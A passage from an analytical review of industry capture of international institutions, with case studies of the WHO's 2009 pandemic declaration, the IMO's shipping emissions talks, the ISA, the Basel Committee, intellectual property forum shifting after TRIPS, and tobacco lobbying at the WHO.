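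Attendance may matter more the longer negotiations last. By October 2026, the chair of the plastic treaty talks thought a deal was possible in March 2027, more than two years after the original deadline, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). Every extra session adds travel and staff costs, as an extra forum would. Delphine Lévi Alvarès of CIEL accused oil-producing states of counting on "exhaustion and dwindling resources" to weaken the treaty, although she said campaigners would stay to the end. The number of industry lobbyists rose by 64 per cent between the third session and the Geneva session. Researchers would need to count public-interest groups at the same sessions to learn whether delay drove them away.

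Participant lists also do not cover meetings closed to observers. Eco-Business' *As plastic talks move behind closed doors, observers worry* reports that some supporters of a strong agreement felt excluded when the deadlocked talks restarted. If observers are shut out, influence would depend on who could reach governments privately, and the published list could look more balanced than the negotiations were.

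### Comparing one forum with several

Lobbyists made up close to 6 per cent of participants at the plastics talks in Busan, nearly double their share at COP29. The plastics talks are a newer, separate forum that deals with many of the same companies, but this difference gives the attendance argument only limited support. The plastics count includes the chemical industry, and climate conferences attract tens of thousands of people, many of whom do not negotiate. Their presence lowers the industry's share without reducing its contact with governments.

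A comparison over time within the climate talks suggests the opposite. *Individual Attendance Data for over 30 Years of International Climate Talks*, by Blinova, Emuru and Bagozzi (2024), covers individual participants, and *Behind success or failure* explains that the data include their organisations and job titles. McGinnis used these data to compare the 2015 and 2024 conferences and found that the fossil fuel industry's share of attendees rose by 236 per cent and that of other companies by 322 per cent, while the share from international non-governmental organisations fell by 34 per cent.

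The ratio of fossil fuel representatives to people from international non-governmental organisations therefore grew about fivefold within one forum. Two public-interest groups, youth organisations and small non-governmental groups, also increased their shares. Still, this shows that business can greatly increase its numerical advantage even when the number of forums stays the same, so a lopsided participant list in a regime complex would not prove that fragmentation caused the imbalance.

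Researchers can get closer to an answer by tracking organisations instead of meetings. Amandine Orsini examined participants in several forums on forestry and genetic resources in *Multi-Forum Non-State Actors*, part of the Earth System Governance Project's *Special Issue on the Institutional Fragmentation of Global Environmental Governance*. If attendance costs determine who participates, the organisations active in many forums should be mainly trade associations and a few large charities, while smaller groups should appear in only one or two. Participating in several forums could also give an organisation advantages that attendance counts would miss, such as learning what a government has conceded in one forum and citing it in another. But forestry already had several institutions, so studying it cannot show who would have attended a central one.

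Broader comparisons, such as *The Opening Up of International Organizations* (2013) by Jonas Tallberg and colleagues, often measure the right to attend. That right is a poor substitute for attendance when testing this argument, because a charity can have observer status at ten institutions but only enough money to attend meetings at two.

Researchers have tracked young people's participation across the UN climate, biodiversity and sustainable development talks from 1993 to 2024. A similar record for trade associations and charities, beginning before governments split or merged a forum, would test the attendance argument directly. It would need to include company staff in national delegations, because otherwise an industry whose staff stopped attending as observers and joined those delegations would seem to have left.

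## Case studies of industries facing a single main institution

A case history can follow one decision from the first lobbying to the final text, while participant lists show only who attended. Four institutions each hold most of the international authority over an issue: the WHO over pandemic alerts, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) over emissions from ships, the International Seabed Authority (ISA) over deep-sea mining, and the Basel Committee over bank capital. If the single-target argument is right, all four should attract capture.

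These case studies show how industries reached decision-makers and what happened when others objected. They cannot show how often industries capture central institutions, because researchers and journalists mostly studied these institutions after someone suspected capture, and few people investigate a little-known technical body that seems to work well.

### The World Health Organization in the 2009 flu pandemic

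The WHO cannot order governments to buy vaccine, but in 2009 several European governments had "sleeping contracts" with drug companies that would take effect once the WHO declared a pandemic. The WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, made that decision with advice from an Emergency Committee whose membership was secret. A company that wanted to sell vaccine across Europe could therefore focus on influencing that one decision.

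*The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010), a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, gives the fullest account of the charges. The Assembly was then made up of national parliamentarians from 47 countries. Chan first convened the committee on 25 April 2009, after cases of H1N1 "swine flu" appeared in Mexico and the United States. In early May the WHO changed the description of a flu pandemic on its website. The old text referred to "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", while the new text said a pandemic could be mild. On 11 June, with confirmed cases in 74 countries, Chan declared a pandemic.

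Most cases turned out to be mild, and critics argued that the declaration had been possible only because of the new wording. The WHO replied that it had revised only its description of the alert phases. Flynn records that the WHO denied severity had ever been a condition for the highest phase.

Industry was suspected of influencing the WHO through its expert advisers. In June 2010 a British Medical Journal investigation found "declarable financial conflicts of interests" among them, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Possible WHO Industry Conflict On Pandemic Flu Under Investigation* (2010). Some had done paid work for makers of antiviral drugs and had also helped write the WHO's 2004 advice on stockpiling such drugs. The WHO had not published these ties, which bear more directly on the stockpiling advice than on the pandemic declaration five years later.

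The WHO named the members of the Emergency Committee only after the pandemic ended. Intellectual Property Watch's *Chan Denies Pharma Influence As WHO Review Proceeds* (2010) reports that some had ties to industry. The WHO said it had kept the names secret to protect the experts from outside pressure. It also said an adviser with a conflict of interest could join a general discussion but not make recommendations. Keiji Fukuda, its special adviser on pandemic flu, defended the use of such experts at a hearing in January 2010. In remarks quoted in KFF's *WHO Addresses Handling Of H1N1 At Council Of Europe Meeting*, he said the people with real knowledge often work with many groups, including industry, and that this may or may not bias their advice. Such overlap between expertise and industry ties creates the conditions for information capture.

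The evidence does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for diagnosing capture. Flynn's grounds for suspicion were the early contracts, the companies' large profits and the advisers' professional links. None of these shows that a company acted to bring about the declaration. Chan said that she had never seen "a shred of evidence" that industry profits influenced the WHO's decisions. In 2011, a review committee of outside experts, chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg, found no direct evidence of commercial influence, but criticised the secrecy about the Emergency Committee and the WHO's confusing statements about severity. The WHO appointed the reviewers, so they were less independent than a court would have been.

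The WHO also had its own reasons to act as it did. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, in *WHO decides on the exception?*, argue that treating disease as a security threat gives an international organisation new powers, which then make it easier to declare further emergencies. The WHO had gained authority during the 2003 SARS outbreak by issuing travel warnings without a mandate. New health regulations then gave it formal emergency powers, which it first used in 2009. This would explain excessive alarm even if drug companies had no influence. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen still think that such powers need outside checks, partly because special interests could capture them.

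It is also unclear how far the declaration harmed the public. European governments bought vaccine they did not use, and Flynn feared that people would ignore the next warning. But researchers later estimated that between about 150,000 and 575,000 people died in the first year, far more than the roughly 18,000 deaths that laboratories had confirmed by April 2010. Fukuda preferred a moderate pandemic with plenty of vaccine to a severe one with too little. Chan complained that the supply of vaccine to much of the developing world had been "too little, too late".

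Governments could undo part of the damage themselves. Their responses had varied widely from the start, and by January 2010 some were cancelling orders. The chief executive of the drug company Novartis warned that reliable customers would get preferential treatment in the next pandemic. So companies could put pressure on governments directly, whatever the WHO decided.

#### Review by another international body

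The Assembly's investigation began with a December 2009 motion titled "Faked pandemics", so its sponsors were not neutral. Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Lashes Out As Council Of Europe Preps Hearing On Flu Pandemic* (2010) reports that the WHO called such allegations "wrong and irresponsible". The WHO nevertheless sent officials to the hearings, answered written questions and announced its own review in January 2010. The Assembly adopted a critical resolution that June, and Flynn later testified before the review committee, according to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe.

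The legal scholar Abigail Deshman calls this "horizontal review", in which one international body examines whether another is transparent and accountable. *Horizontal Review between International Organizations* (Deshman, 2011) found that such reviews are relatively rare and attributed this one largely to the two bodies' different memberships. The Assembly represented legislatures, whereas the governments' delegates to the WHO represented executives, and the two groups disagreed about what the WHO was for and to whom it should answer. If the reviewers had come from the same health ministries as the WHO delegates, they might have seen nothing wrong.

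Rosa Raffaelli objected that this was not strictly horizontal review between international organisations. The Assembly is only the deliberative arm of the Council of Europe and can make recommendations to its Committee of Ministers, so its resolution did not state the Council's position to the outside world. Deshman (2013) replied in a rejoinder, also titled *Horizontal Review between International Organizations*, that this was too formalistic, though the two scholars agreed on most of the substance. The objection does matter for the strength of the check, because the Assembly could embarrass the WHO but could not make it release the committee's names.

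Because the Assembly could not trigger a vaccine contract, drug companies had little to gain by capturing it. By contrast, a rival health agency able to issue its own alerts would have given them a second place to seek one. Authority over an issue can therefore stay in one institution while other bodies scrutinise how it uses that authority. The WHO has published the membership of later emergency committees, although Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal (2022) still saw a need for more accountability in its emergency decisions.

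### The International Maritime Organization and ship emissions

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, writes binding rules for international shipping, which produces about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. A majority of its members can adopt a rule that port states then enforce even against ships from countries that opposed it (Prehn 2025, *Breaking Through*). This makes the IMO more valuable to capture than most international institutions.

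Industry has unusually direct access to the International Maritime Organization (IMO). InfluenceMap's *Corporate Capture of the IMO* (2017) found that business representatives sat in 31 per cent of national delegations at a meeting of the IMO's environment committee. DeSmog's *UN Shipping Climate Talks ‘Captured’ by Industry* reports that commercial flag registries, companies that register ships on a country's behalf, led five of the delegations in place of officials. The IMO replied that each country alone decides who is in its delegation, according to Ships & Ports' *IMO refutes criticism efforts emissions reduction*.

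The registries matter because a ship follows the rules of the country whose flag it flies. Some small states run "open registries", which accept foreign-owned ships and charge their owners fees. In 2017 an American company ran the Marshall Islands' registry, helped represent the country at the IMO and supplied about 10 per cent of its yearly non-aid revenue. *Influence and transparency at the IMO*, by Psaraftis and Kontovas, examines the charge more closely and includes these figures, which come from InfluenceMap.

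Members also pay for the IMO largely according to the size of their registered fleets. From 2014 to 2017 Panama contributed £20.5 million, the United States £1.0 million and Germany £0.5 million. Five open registries (Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and the Bahamas) held 52 per cent of the world's commercial fleet in 2018 and provided 43.5 per cent of members' funding.

States that together hold more than half of registered tonnage can overturn a vote by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*. If the five registries' share of tonnage was close to their share of the fleet, they could have blocked a rule that every other member supported.

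#### Did access change decisions?

InfluenceMap said its research showed "conclusively" that the industry had captured the process. It accused three trade associations, led by the International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), of lobbying to delay any climate rules until 2023. The IMO had been slow to act. In 2013 it suspended talks on charging for emissions, and it didn't set its first overall target for cutting them until 2018.

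Psaraftis and Kontovas, drawing partly on their own experience of IMO meetings, were less convinced. InfluenceMap had marked companies and states down for opposing certain measures, but some of those measures had real technical or safety problems. Psaraftis and Kontovas found no evidence of a coordinated attempt to slow progress, and suspected that the IMO moved slowly because influence within it was so fragmented. They accepted that the IMO's rules on representation may unduly favour some participants, and that the presence of companies in national delegations deserved attention.

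Funding was also a poor predictor of how active states were in the climate talks. A second InfluenceMap report, in 2018, found that Panama and Liberia were not particularly active, while Japan, South Korea, Denmark, China and Germany were the most active, judged by their submissions, speaking time and delegation size. InfluenceMap accused Japan of using its economic influence over open registries to resist ambitious policy, but that would be influence by a state rather than by a registry.

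Studies of how the IMO makes decisions suggest access helps industry more on some issues than on others. *Explaining industry influence in the International Maritime Organization* found that delegates accept industry's technical arguments if they seem sound, but resist them on issues they regard as too political. These unwritten norms limit capture more than any formal rule does. They may protect an emissions target better than they protect the technical guidelines that determine how much the target achieves.

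Prehn, who once worked for the trade association Danish Maritime, concludes from long participation that the chair of a negotiation has more influence over contentious issues than any state or company. The chair chooses which options members consider and when they decide, and the result may match no delegation's wishes. A company might therefore gain more by influencing the choice of chair than by sending many representatives. The Loop's *Small green firms beat big polluters in clean shipping negotiations* describes two negotiations in which smaller firms with green interests prevailed over large polluters, including one on banning heavy fuel oil in parts of the Arctic.

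#### The Net-Zero Framework

The IMO failed to adopt its main climate measure, the Net-Zero Framework, in 2025 and again in 2026, more because of governments than because of shipping companies. Members had approved a draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, as Renewable Matter's *United States halted the adoption of the Net Zero Framework* reports. The draft set two tiers of limits on the emissions intensity of ships' fuel. A ship that missed them would have to buy "remedial units" at a price that depended on how far it fell short. The money would go into a fund to help developing countries clean up their shipping, among other uses.

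The United States had already walked out of the April meeting and warned of "reciprocal measures". It repeated its threats in August and, before the adoption meeting in October, listed possible penalties including visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025). Three American cabinet members promised to fight the plan by "imposing costs on countries if they support" it (AFP, *US threatens to sanction nations that back shipping carbon tax*, 2025). On 17 October members voted by 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year (DNV, *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*, 2025). In April, 63 members had approved the draft, compared with the 49 who wanted to continue in October, although the two votes were on different questions.

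Talks resumed in 2026, and the framework survived a September round largely intact despite pressure from the United States and several oil producers (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*). But at the meeting that ended on 4 December, members again failed to adopt it. They agreed instead on an outline for a new text and will negotiate that text in April 2027. Under the outline, rules would take effect in 2029 and ships would have to comply from 2030 (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

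The outline is weaker than the framework. It replaces the two tiers with a single limit that would later split in two, and it leaves the new targets undecided. It would also let companies that miss their targets invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, so they could profit from a breach if those investments earned a return. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) traces this option to a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq.

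Nine of the main shipowners' associations, including all three that InfluenceMap had accused in 2017, called for a single global framework in November 2026 (MarineLink, *Shipping Organizations Urges IMO Agreement on GHG Regulations*, 2026). The ICS said that it was disappointed by the lack of a deal in December, and that owners and fuel producers needed certainty before they could invest (Ship & Bunker, *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework*, 2026). However, a coalition of 107 shipping organisations had asked for an alternative to the original plan (Schuler, *Shipping Coalition Calls for Alternative Global Climate Framework as IMO Talks Open*, 2026). Some owners may therefore have welcomed a softer text even if they disliked the delay.

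The better-supported explanation is pressure from the United States and opposition from governments that earn money from oil. The United States also cited costs to consumers and its own merchant fleet. Oil companies may have encouraged these governments, but nothing in the public record shows that they caused the outcome. The episode still supports one part of the single-target argument, because the United States could threaten every supporter of the plan over a single vote.

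Other forums offer some correction. The European Union began charging ships for emissions in 2024, and the ICS wants an IMO measure to replace such regional charges so that owners do not pay twice. Prehn finds that, even with a majority in favour, the IMO seldom decides a contentious issue unless the alternative is an undesirable status quo or rules made by another institution. Fragmentation, or the threat of it, can push a central body to act. Tuvalu's foreign minister, disappointed by the December talks, spoke of going to the International Court of Justice.

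Some member states have resisted reform of the IMO. After critics called for more openness in 2018, the IMO agreed to set up a working group on reform. Six countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Panama and the Marshall Islands, warned that wider access to information "could lead to outside influence", according to Transparency International's *Obstacles to reform at UN shipping agency threaten climate goals* (2018).

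### The International Seabed Authority and deep-sea mining

The International Seabed Authority (ISA) controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats this part of the ocean floor as the common heritage of mankind. The ISA has granted about 30 exploration contracts but had not allowed commercial mining by the end of 2025. A company needs a member state to sponsor it. The ISA must both organise mining and protect the marine environment. The United States once combined similar duties in a maritime agency but later separated them.

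Its voting rules give a small group of experts a lot of influence. A Legal and Technical Commission, which meets mostly in private, reviews each application. Some commissioners have worked for organisations that hold exploration contracts. If the Commission recommends approval, the 36-member Council must approve the application unless two-thirds of those voting, including a majority in each of the Council's interest groups, reject it. A company that persuaded the Commission would therefore need support from only a minority of the Council.

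Most of the accusations concerned the secretariat and The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that Nauru and Tonga sponsored. The New York Times reported in 2022 that ISA staff had given the company's executives data on valuable seabed areas reserved for developing countries. Critics also cited Secretary-General Michael Lodge's appearance in a promotional video for the company. In 2023 a German minister accused Lodge of taking sides against governments that wanted to slow down. The secretariat's income depends partly on contractors' fees, which gives it a reason to want mining to go ahead.

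The ISA denied that it had shared data improperly, and Lodge rejected the accusation of bias. Their strongest defence is that the treaty provides for mining, so officials who prepare for it are doing their job. Developing countries that sponsor a company may also want the income for their own people. Because the treaty contains both of the conflicting aims, it is hard to say that the secretariat departed from the public interest.

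The company had access but did not get the rules it wanted. In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Council two years to finish its mining regulations. The Council missed the July 2023 deadline, and a growing number of governments called for a pause or moratorium on mining. In August 2024 member states voted 79 to 34 to replace Lodge with Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer who had promised more transparency. The election by the whole membership was an effective check on the secretariat, though it left the Commission and its voting rule in place.

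The Metals Company then turned to the United States, which has never joined the Law of the Sea convention. A 1980 American law lets the government license seabed mining in international waters, and in March 2025 the company announced that it would apply under that law. In April President Trump ordered officials to speed up such licences, and the company's American subsidiary applied within days. Carvalho objected that no state could lawfully authorise mining there on its own, and the ISA's Council later asked the Commission to look into whether contractors were meeting their obligations.

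This was forum shifting by a firm, but it depended on a powerful state willing to act outside the treaty. It also shows a limit of the single-target argument. The ISA was the sole target only while every government that could offer an alternative declined to.

### The Basel Committee and bank capital

The Basel Committee brings together central bankers and bank supervisors. Its standards have no legal force, but more than 100 countries have adopted versions of them. Its members originally came from a small group of rich countries, and most of the banks its rules affect had no supervisor on the committee.

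The Basel Committee's second set of standards, Basel II, appeared in 2004 after six years of work. It let large banks use their own risk models to calculate their capital requirements. The largest international banks had lobbied for this, mainly through an association, the Institute of International Finance. National supervisors later favoured large German banks under this system.

The political scientist Ranjit Lall concluded in *From failure to failure* (2012) that these banks had captured the process. In his account, the banks that knew most about the negotiations and had personal ties to the negotiators arrived first and shaped the proposals. Smaller banks and those in developing countries arrived when the main choices were hard to reverse. The results fit this explanation. When American regulators tested the new rules on 26 banks, the capital requirement fell by more than 26 per cent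 for half of them. Small banks, which could not afford such models, gained much less.

Kevin Young reached a different conclusion in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, published in the same year. He compared what the banks asked for with what the Committee did, and found that the banks' exceptional access did not reliably bring influence. For example, banks wanted to use models of the risk of their whole loan portfolios, but the Committee let them estimate only certain inputs to its own formula. The Committee also introduced a charge, opposed by many banks, for losses from fraud and failed systems.

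The disagreement is partly about method. Lall gives more weight to who gained, which risks the error that Carpenter and Moss found in early work on capture. Young gives more weight to specific demands, and so may miss earlier influence over what the Committee thought possible. If supervisors came to believe that banks' models were the best measure of risk, the banks could lose many arguments and still get a system that suited them. Berman would call this information capture. Lall makes a good case that large banks shaped the general approach, but Young shows that they did not control the Committee.

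The Committee corrected the standard only after a financial crisis. It admitted large emerging economies as members in 2009 and agreed on stricter standards in 2010, which raised the minimum for the best-quality capital from 2 to 4.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets and added a buffer of 2.5 per cent. In 2017 it also limited the benefit banks get from using their own models, so that a bank's risk-weighted assets can no longer fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standard method would give. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €47 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. Some national regulators had acted earlier. In response to the American test results, regulators there delayed Basel II and added temporary floors. They could do this because the central standard did not bind the United States, which avoided part of the damage as a result.

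### Likelihood, damage and reversibility

| Institution | Strength of the evidence for capture | Possible damage | Ease of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Advisers had conflicts of interest, but nobody has linked them to the declaration | Wasted spending and lost trust | Governments cancelled orders within months |
| IMO | Industry had strong access, but its effect is disputed; state pressure explains the recent failures better | Years of additional emissions | Slow, since past emissions remain in the air |
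| ISA | The secretariat seemed close to one company, which did not get its rules | Lasting harm to deep-sea life | Members replaced the Secretary-General, but the company turned elsewhere |
| Basel Committee | Large banks gained, and probably shaped the approach | Weaker banks in many countries | Six years and a financial crisis |

None of the four cases clearly meets Carpenter and Moss's standard. The Basel case comes closest, perhaps because banks' gains are easy to measure. The lack of proof is weak evidence that these institutions avoided capture, since three of the four took important decisions or advice in private.

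A few insiders were more useful to industry than many observers. Industry is suspected of gaining influence through a secret committee, company staff in government delegations, a small technical commission and early contact with supervisors. Counts of observers, like those at Codex, would have missed nearly all of these channels. A poorer group that could afford to attend every public session would still have been absent from the most important discussions.

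The damage from capture depended more on how closely governments followed an institution than on how central it was. Basel II could do harm in many countries because so many adopted it, whereas governments responded to the WHO's declaration in very different ways. Letting governments decide whether to follow a rule limits the harm if the rule is captured, but they may also use that freedom to ignore good rules.

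Most of the corrections came from people the suspected captor had not influenced: parliamentarians in the WHO case, the wider membership at the ISA, and American regulators who tested Basel II on their own banks. None of them needed a rival international rule-maker. Where a rival existed, its effect depended on who used it. European carbon charges gave shipowners a reason to want a global rule, but a mining company could use American licensing to avoid one.

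## Case studies of industries working across several institutions

The company that wanted to mine the seabed had only one real alternative to the International Seabed Authority. Drug companies, film studios and cigarette makers have had many forums to choose from, and so have the governments and campaigners who oppose them. Their disputes have lasted for decades, so we can see which side gained each time an issue moved from one forum to another.

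### Intellectual property

#### From the patent agency to the trade talks

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making or selling an invention for a fixed period. Until the 1990s, governments decided largely for themselves what patents should cover. India's 1970 law allowed patents on methods of making a drug but not on the drug itself, so Indian companies could make the same drug by another method and sell it for much less. Foreign companies such as Pfizer lost market share as a result.

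The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, administered the main international patent rules, the Paris Convention of 1883. By the mid-1980s, two-thirds of the convention's members were developing countries. They wanted more freedom to issue compulsory licences, which let someone other than the patent's owner make the product, usually in return for a royalty. Talks on revising the convention began in 1980 and had failed by 1985. The United States had hoped for stronger protection but ended up defending the existing rules almost alone. According to *Who Owns the Knowledge Economy?* (Drahos and Braithwaite, 2004), American drug companies and other industries concluded that WIPO could no longer give them the standards they wanted.

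They turned to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO. Patents did not obviously belong there, since trade talks aim to open markets and a patent is a temporary monopoly. But governments could enforce a trade agreement with sanctions, and access to the American market gave the United States more to bargain with.

In 1981 Pfizer's chief executive, Edmund Pratt, became chair of a committee that advised the US trade representative. Its task force on intellectual property, led by John Opel of IBM, proposed a binding code in the next round of GATT talks, bilateral negotiations in the meantime, and trade sanctions against countries that refused. In 1984 Congress let the president consider a developing country's record on intellectual property before granting it duty-free access to the American market. It also authorised sanctions under Section 301 of the Trade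 Act.

The governments of other rich countries were less interested. In 1986 the trade representative, Clayton Yeutter, told Pratt and Opel that those governments were under no pressure from their own industries, and asked whether the two men could arrange some. Pratt and Opel formed a committee of 13 companies, including Merck, Monsanto and General Motors, which sent delegations to Europe in June and Japan in August. The trade round opened that September with intellectual property on the agenda.

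American industry was divided. Sell (2010), in *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy*, reports that film, music and book companies preferred bilateral pressure. They feared that governments would bargain away copyright protection in talks covering many subjects. Yeutter's office had to win them over, and they agreed only on condition that it kept its power to act against individual countries.

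India and Brazil held out until 1989, insisting that intellectual property belonged in WIPO. By then, refusing could bring American tariffs. In October 1988 the United States imposed $39 million of tariff increases on Brazilian goods because Brazil did not grant patents on medicines. Brazil challenged the tariffs under GATT, but in 1990 it began drafting a patent law, and the United States lifted the tariffs. Often the threat of tariffs was enough. Of the 95 Section 301 cases that American officials had opened by the end of 1994, only 11 concerned intellectual property, and of those only this one led to punitive tariffs.

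Suppose a patent agreement would cost a developing country $10 million a year. The country will refuse to sign if it can keep the existing rules instead. But if refusing leads to tariffs that cost it $15 million a year, signing is cheaper, even though the agreement is no better. Sell argues that Section 301 changed developing countries' choice in this way. They had thought they were choosing between WIPO and GATT, but by the late 1980s they were choosing between GATT and American sanctions.

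In April 1994 governments signed the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which requires almost all WTO members to grant 20-year patents in every field of technology, including medicines. Officials from some developing countries defended it as a concession made in return for a deal on farm trade, which Drahos and Braithwaite think was worth much less to them. Sell adds that some negotiators lacked the technical knowledge to understand what they were accepting, but India and Brazil had that knowledge and still gave way.

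Drahos and Braithwaite conclude that a small group captured American trade policy. Sell thinks the relationship was more complicated than capture, because the government also shaped what companies wanted. Yeutter asked companies to apply pressure abroad, and his office persuaded reluctant ones to support the GATT strategy. But the office also relied on companies' estimates of their own losses from copying, which created a clear risk of information capture. The estimates appeared in government reports, and companies had good reason to exaggerate them, because large losses moved a country up the office's list of priorities.

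The case meets part of Carpenter and Moss's standard for diagnosing capture unusually well, because the companies stated their aims and pursued them for years. It is harder to decide which public was harmed. American consumers already lived under strong patent laws, and the American economy gained from royalties from abroad. Most of the harm was to people in other countries, whom the trade representative had no duty to serve.

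The companies moved from one global institution to another that suited them better, as Benvenisti and Downs would expect. They did not benefit from a large number of forums at this stage, but if WIPO had been the only possible forum, the stalemate there would have left India's and Brazil's laws in place.

#### Health, biodiversity and human rights

Developing countries and campaigners soon moved intellectual property too, into forums on public health, biodiversity, plant genetic resources and human rights, whose institutions were closer to their interests (Helfer, *Regime Shifting*). They often meant to return to the original forum. For example, developing countries encouraged bodies such as the WHO to address the balance between patents and health, then used the results to argue for exceptions in the WTO (Alter and Meunier).

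They gained most on health. In 1999 the WHO's members asked its staff to study how trade agreements affected access to medicines. Drug companies, 39 in all, were then suing South Africa over a law that would have made cheaper medicines easier to obtain. In early 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a combination of AIDS drugs for $350 a year per patient, compared with the more than $10,000 that patent holders had charged. The 39 companies dropped their lawsuit that April, after worldwide protests. That month the UN Commission on Human Rights also passed a Brazilian resolution on access to AIDS drugs by 52 votes to none, with the United States abstaining.

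In November 2001 the WTO's members adopted the Doha Declaration, which confirmed that governments could use the exceptions in TRIPS to protect public health. The declaration also let the least developed countries postpone drug patents, and they now have until 2033 to introduce them.

Governments have used these exceptions regularly. Dunn, ’t Hoen and colleagues (2026), in *TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines*, found 149 occasions between 2001 and 2024 when a government issued, announced or received a formal request for a compulsory licence. Governments issued licences in 61 per cent of these cases. Even when a licence never took effect, the threat of one sometimes led the patent's owner to cut its price or license the drug voluntarily. Dunn and colleagues also recorded 46 uses of the postponement for the least developed countries, 34 of them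 for HIV medicines.

One exception, which allows countries to produce medicines for export to countries without drug factories, has had very little effect. The WTO created it because a country without factories gains nothing from a licence to manufacture. Dunn and colleagues found five attempts to use the system. Only one succeeded, when Canada shipped AIDS drugs to Rwanda under a 2007 licence. The others failed because of administrative delays or a lack of response.

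Rich countries have increasingly used the exceptions that poorer ones defended. Their share of compulsory licence cases rose from 15 per cent in 2005–2014 to 54 per cent in 2015–2024, as expensive treatments for cancer and rare diseases strained their health budgets. Poorer countries may still face more pressure not to use these exceptions. When India and South Africa asked the WTO in 2020 to suspend intellectual property rules for Covid-19 products, members took until June 2022 to agree on a much narrower measure that covered only vaccines.

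Outside health, the gains were smaller or slower. In 2001 members of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted a treaty that created a shared pool of seeds from major crops. Recipients may not claim rights that would restrict access to the seeds in the form received, but the treaty is less clear about seeds that a company has modified. Under the biodiversity convention, countries won the right to a share of the benefits when others use their plants and animals. They also wanted patent applicants to disclose where such material came from, but the WTO never agreed. WIPO's members finally adopted a disclosure treaty in May 2024, but it largely rules out cancelling a patent because its owner failed to disclose.

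In the human rights forums, developing countries won non-binding resolutions and expert opinions. These were most useful as arguments elsewhere, as Brazil's resolution was in the months before Doha.

#### Bilateral deals and the failure of ACTA

The United States continued its bilateral pressure after TRIPS. Its 2000 trade agreement with Jordan contained stronger patent rules than TRIPS, as did many later American and European agreements. These "TRIPS-plus" rules include longer patents and data exclusivity, which prevents a generic company from relying on the original maker's clinical trials to get its copy approved.

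Tenni, Moir and colleagues (2022), in *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?*, reviewed 91 studies and found that TRIPS-plus rules were generally associated with higher prices and later access to medicines. Many of the studies of trade agreements were forecasts, but the evidence from Jordan is retrospective. One study found that data exclusivity left 79 per cent of the medicines launched there by 21 multinational companies between 2001 and 2006 without a generic competitor. Another estimated that delays to generic drugs cost private consumers about $18 million in 2004. Few of the 91 studies covered the poorest countries.

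In the 2000s the dispute also spread to enforcement. Sell (2008) describes a campaign that hundreds of global companies ran simultaneously in Interpol, WIPO, the WHO, regional trade agreements and talks on an Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA). The WHO part of the campaign was IMPACT, a partnership against fake medicines. Fake medicines are a serious danger in poor countries, but critics whom Berman cites accused the industry of using the partnership to enforce intellectual property rights instead. A generic drug can infringe a trademark and still be safe. In 2017 the WHO's members replaced "counterfeit" with "falsified" to distinguish fake medicines from intellectual property infringement.

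Few public-interest groups could follow a campaign in so many places, so the attendance argument should be strongest here. Yet the industry's most ambitious project, ACTA, failed. Its negotiators came mainly from rich countries, with no delegations from India, Brazil or China, and they kept early drafts secret. When the text became public, internet users and civil liberties groups joined the campaigners for cheaper medicines. In July 2012 the European Parliament rejected the agreement by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions, the first time it had used its new power to reject a trade agreement. Jasserand (2012) reports in *European Parliament* that five of the Parliament's committees had already opposed the text and more than 2 million people had signed a petition against it.

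The governments behind ACTA avoided a fight in WIPO or the WTO by creating a small forum without their usual opponents. They still needed approval at home, where opponents had votes. The need for domestic approval is a weaker safeguard when a government can make a rule without its legislature's consent, as with many technical standards.

Neither side has won permanently. Sell compares the dispute to a game of cat and mouse in *The Global Battle Over Intellectual Property*. When the United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership in 2017, the remaining members suspended many of the intellectual property rules it had wanted.

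### Tobacco

#### An industry inside the WHO

The tobacco industry allows a different comparison, because one forum excluded it while others remained open to it. Much of the evidence comes from internal company documents that American lawsuits made public in the 1990s. In 2000 a WHO-appointed expert committee used them to write *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities at the World Health Organization*.

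The committee found that companies had secretly paid scientists and consultants, some with positions at the WHO or links to it, and had tried to discredit research on passive smoking. The companies also worked through other UN bodies. They funded and directed an association of tobacco growers, which lobbied the FAO and developing countries' delegates to treat tobacco control as a threat to poor farmers. The FAO had its own reasons to listen because it was responsible for farming. Fragmentation helped the industry in this case by giving it an institution with a different mission to set against the WHO.

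Tobacco companies were also using trade rules long before the WHO excluded them. In 1989 American cigarette exporters asked the US trade representative to act against Thailand's restrictions on imported cigarettes under Section 301, which drug companies were also using. The following year a GATT panel ruled against the restrictions, but said that Thailand could ban cigarette advertising and take other health measures that treated domestic and foreign brands alike, which Thailand did.

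#### Closing the door

In 2003 the WHO's members adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which now has more than 180 parties. Article 5.3 requires the parties to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial and other vested interests. Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to meet the industry openly and only when strictly necessary, to refuse partnerships with it, and to treat state-owned tobacco companies like any others. Berman notes that the WHO itself now bans any engagement with the industry.

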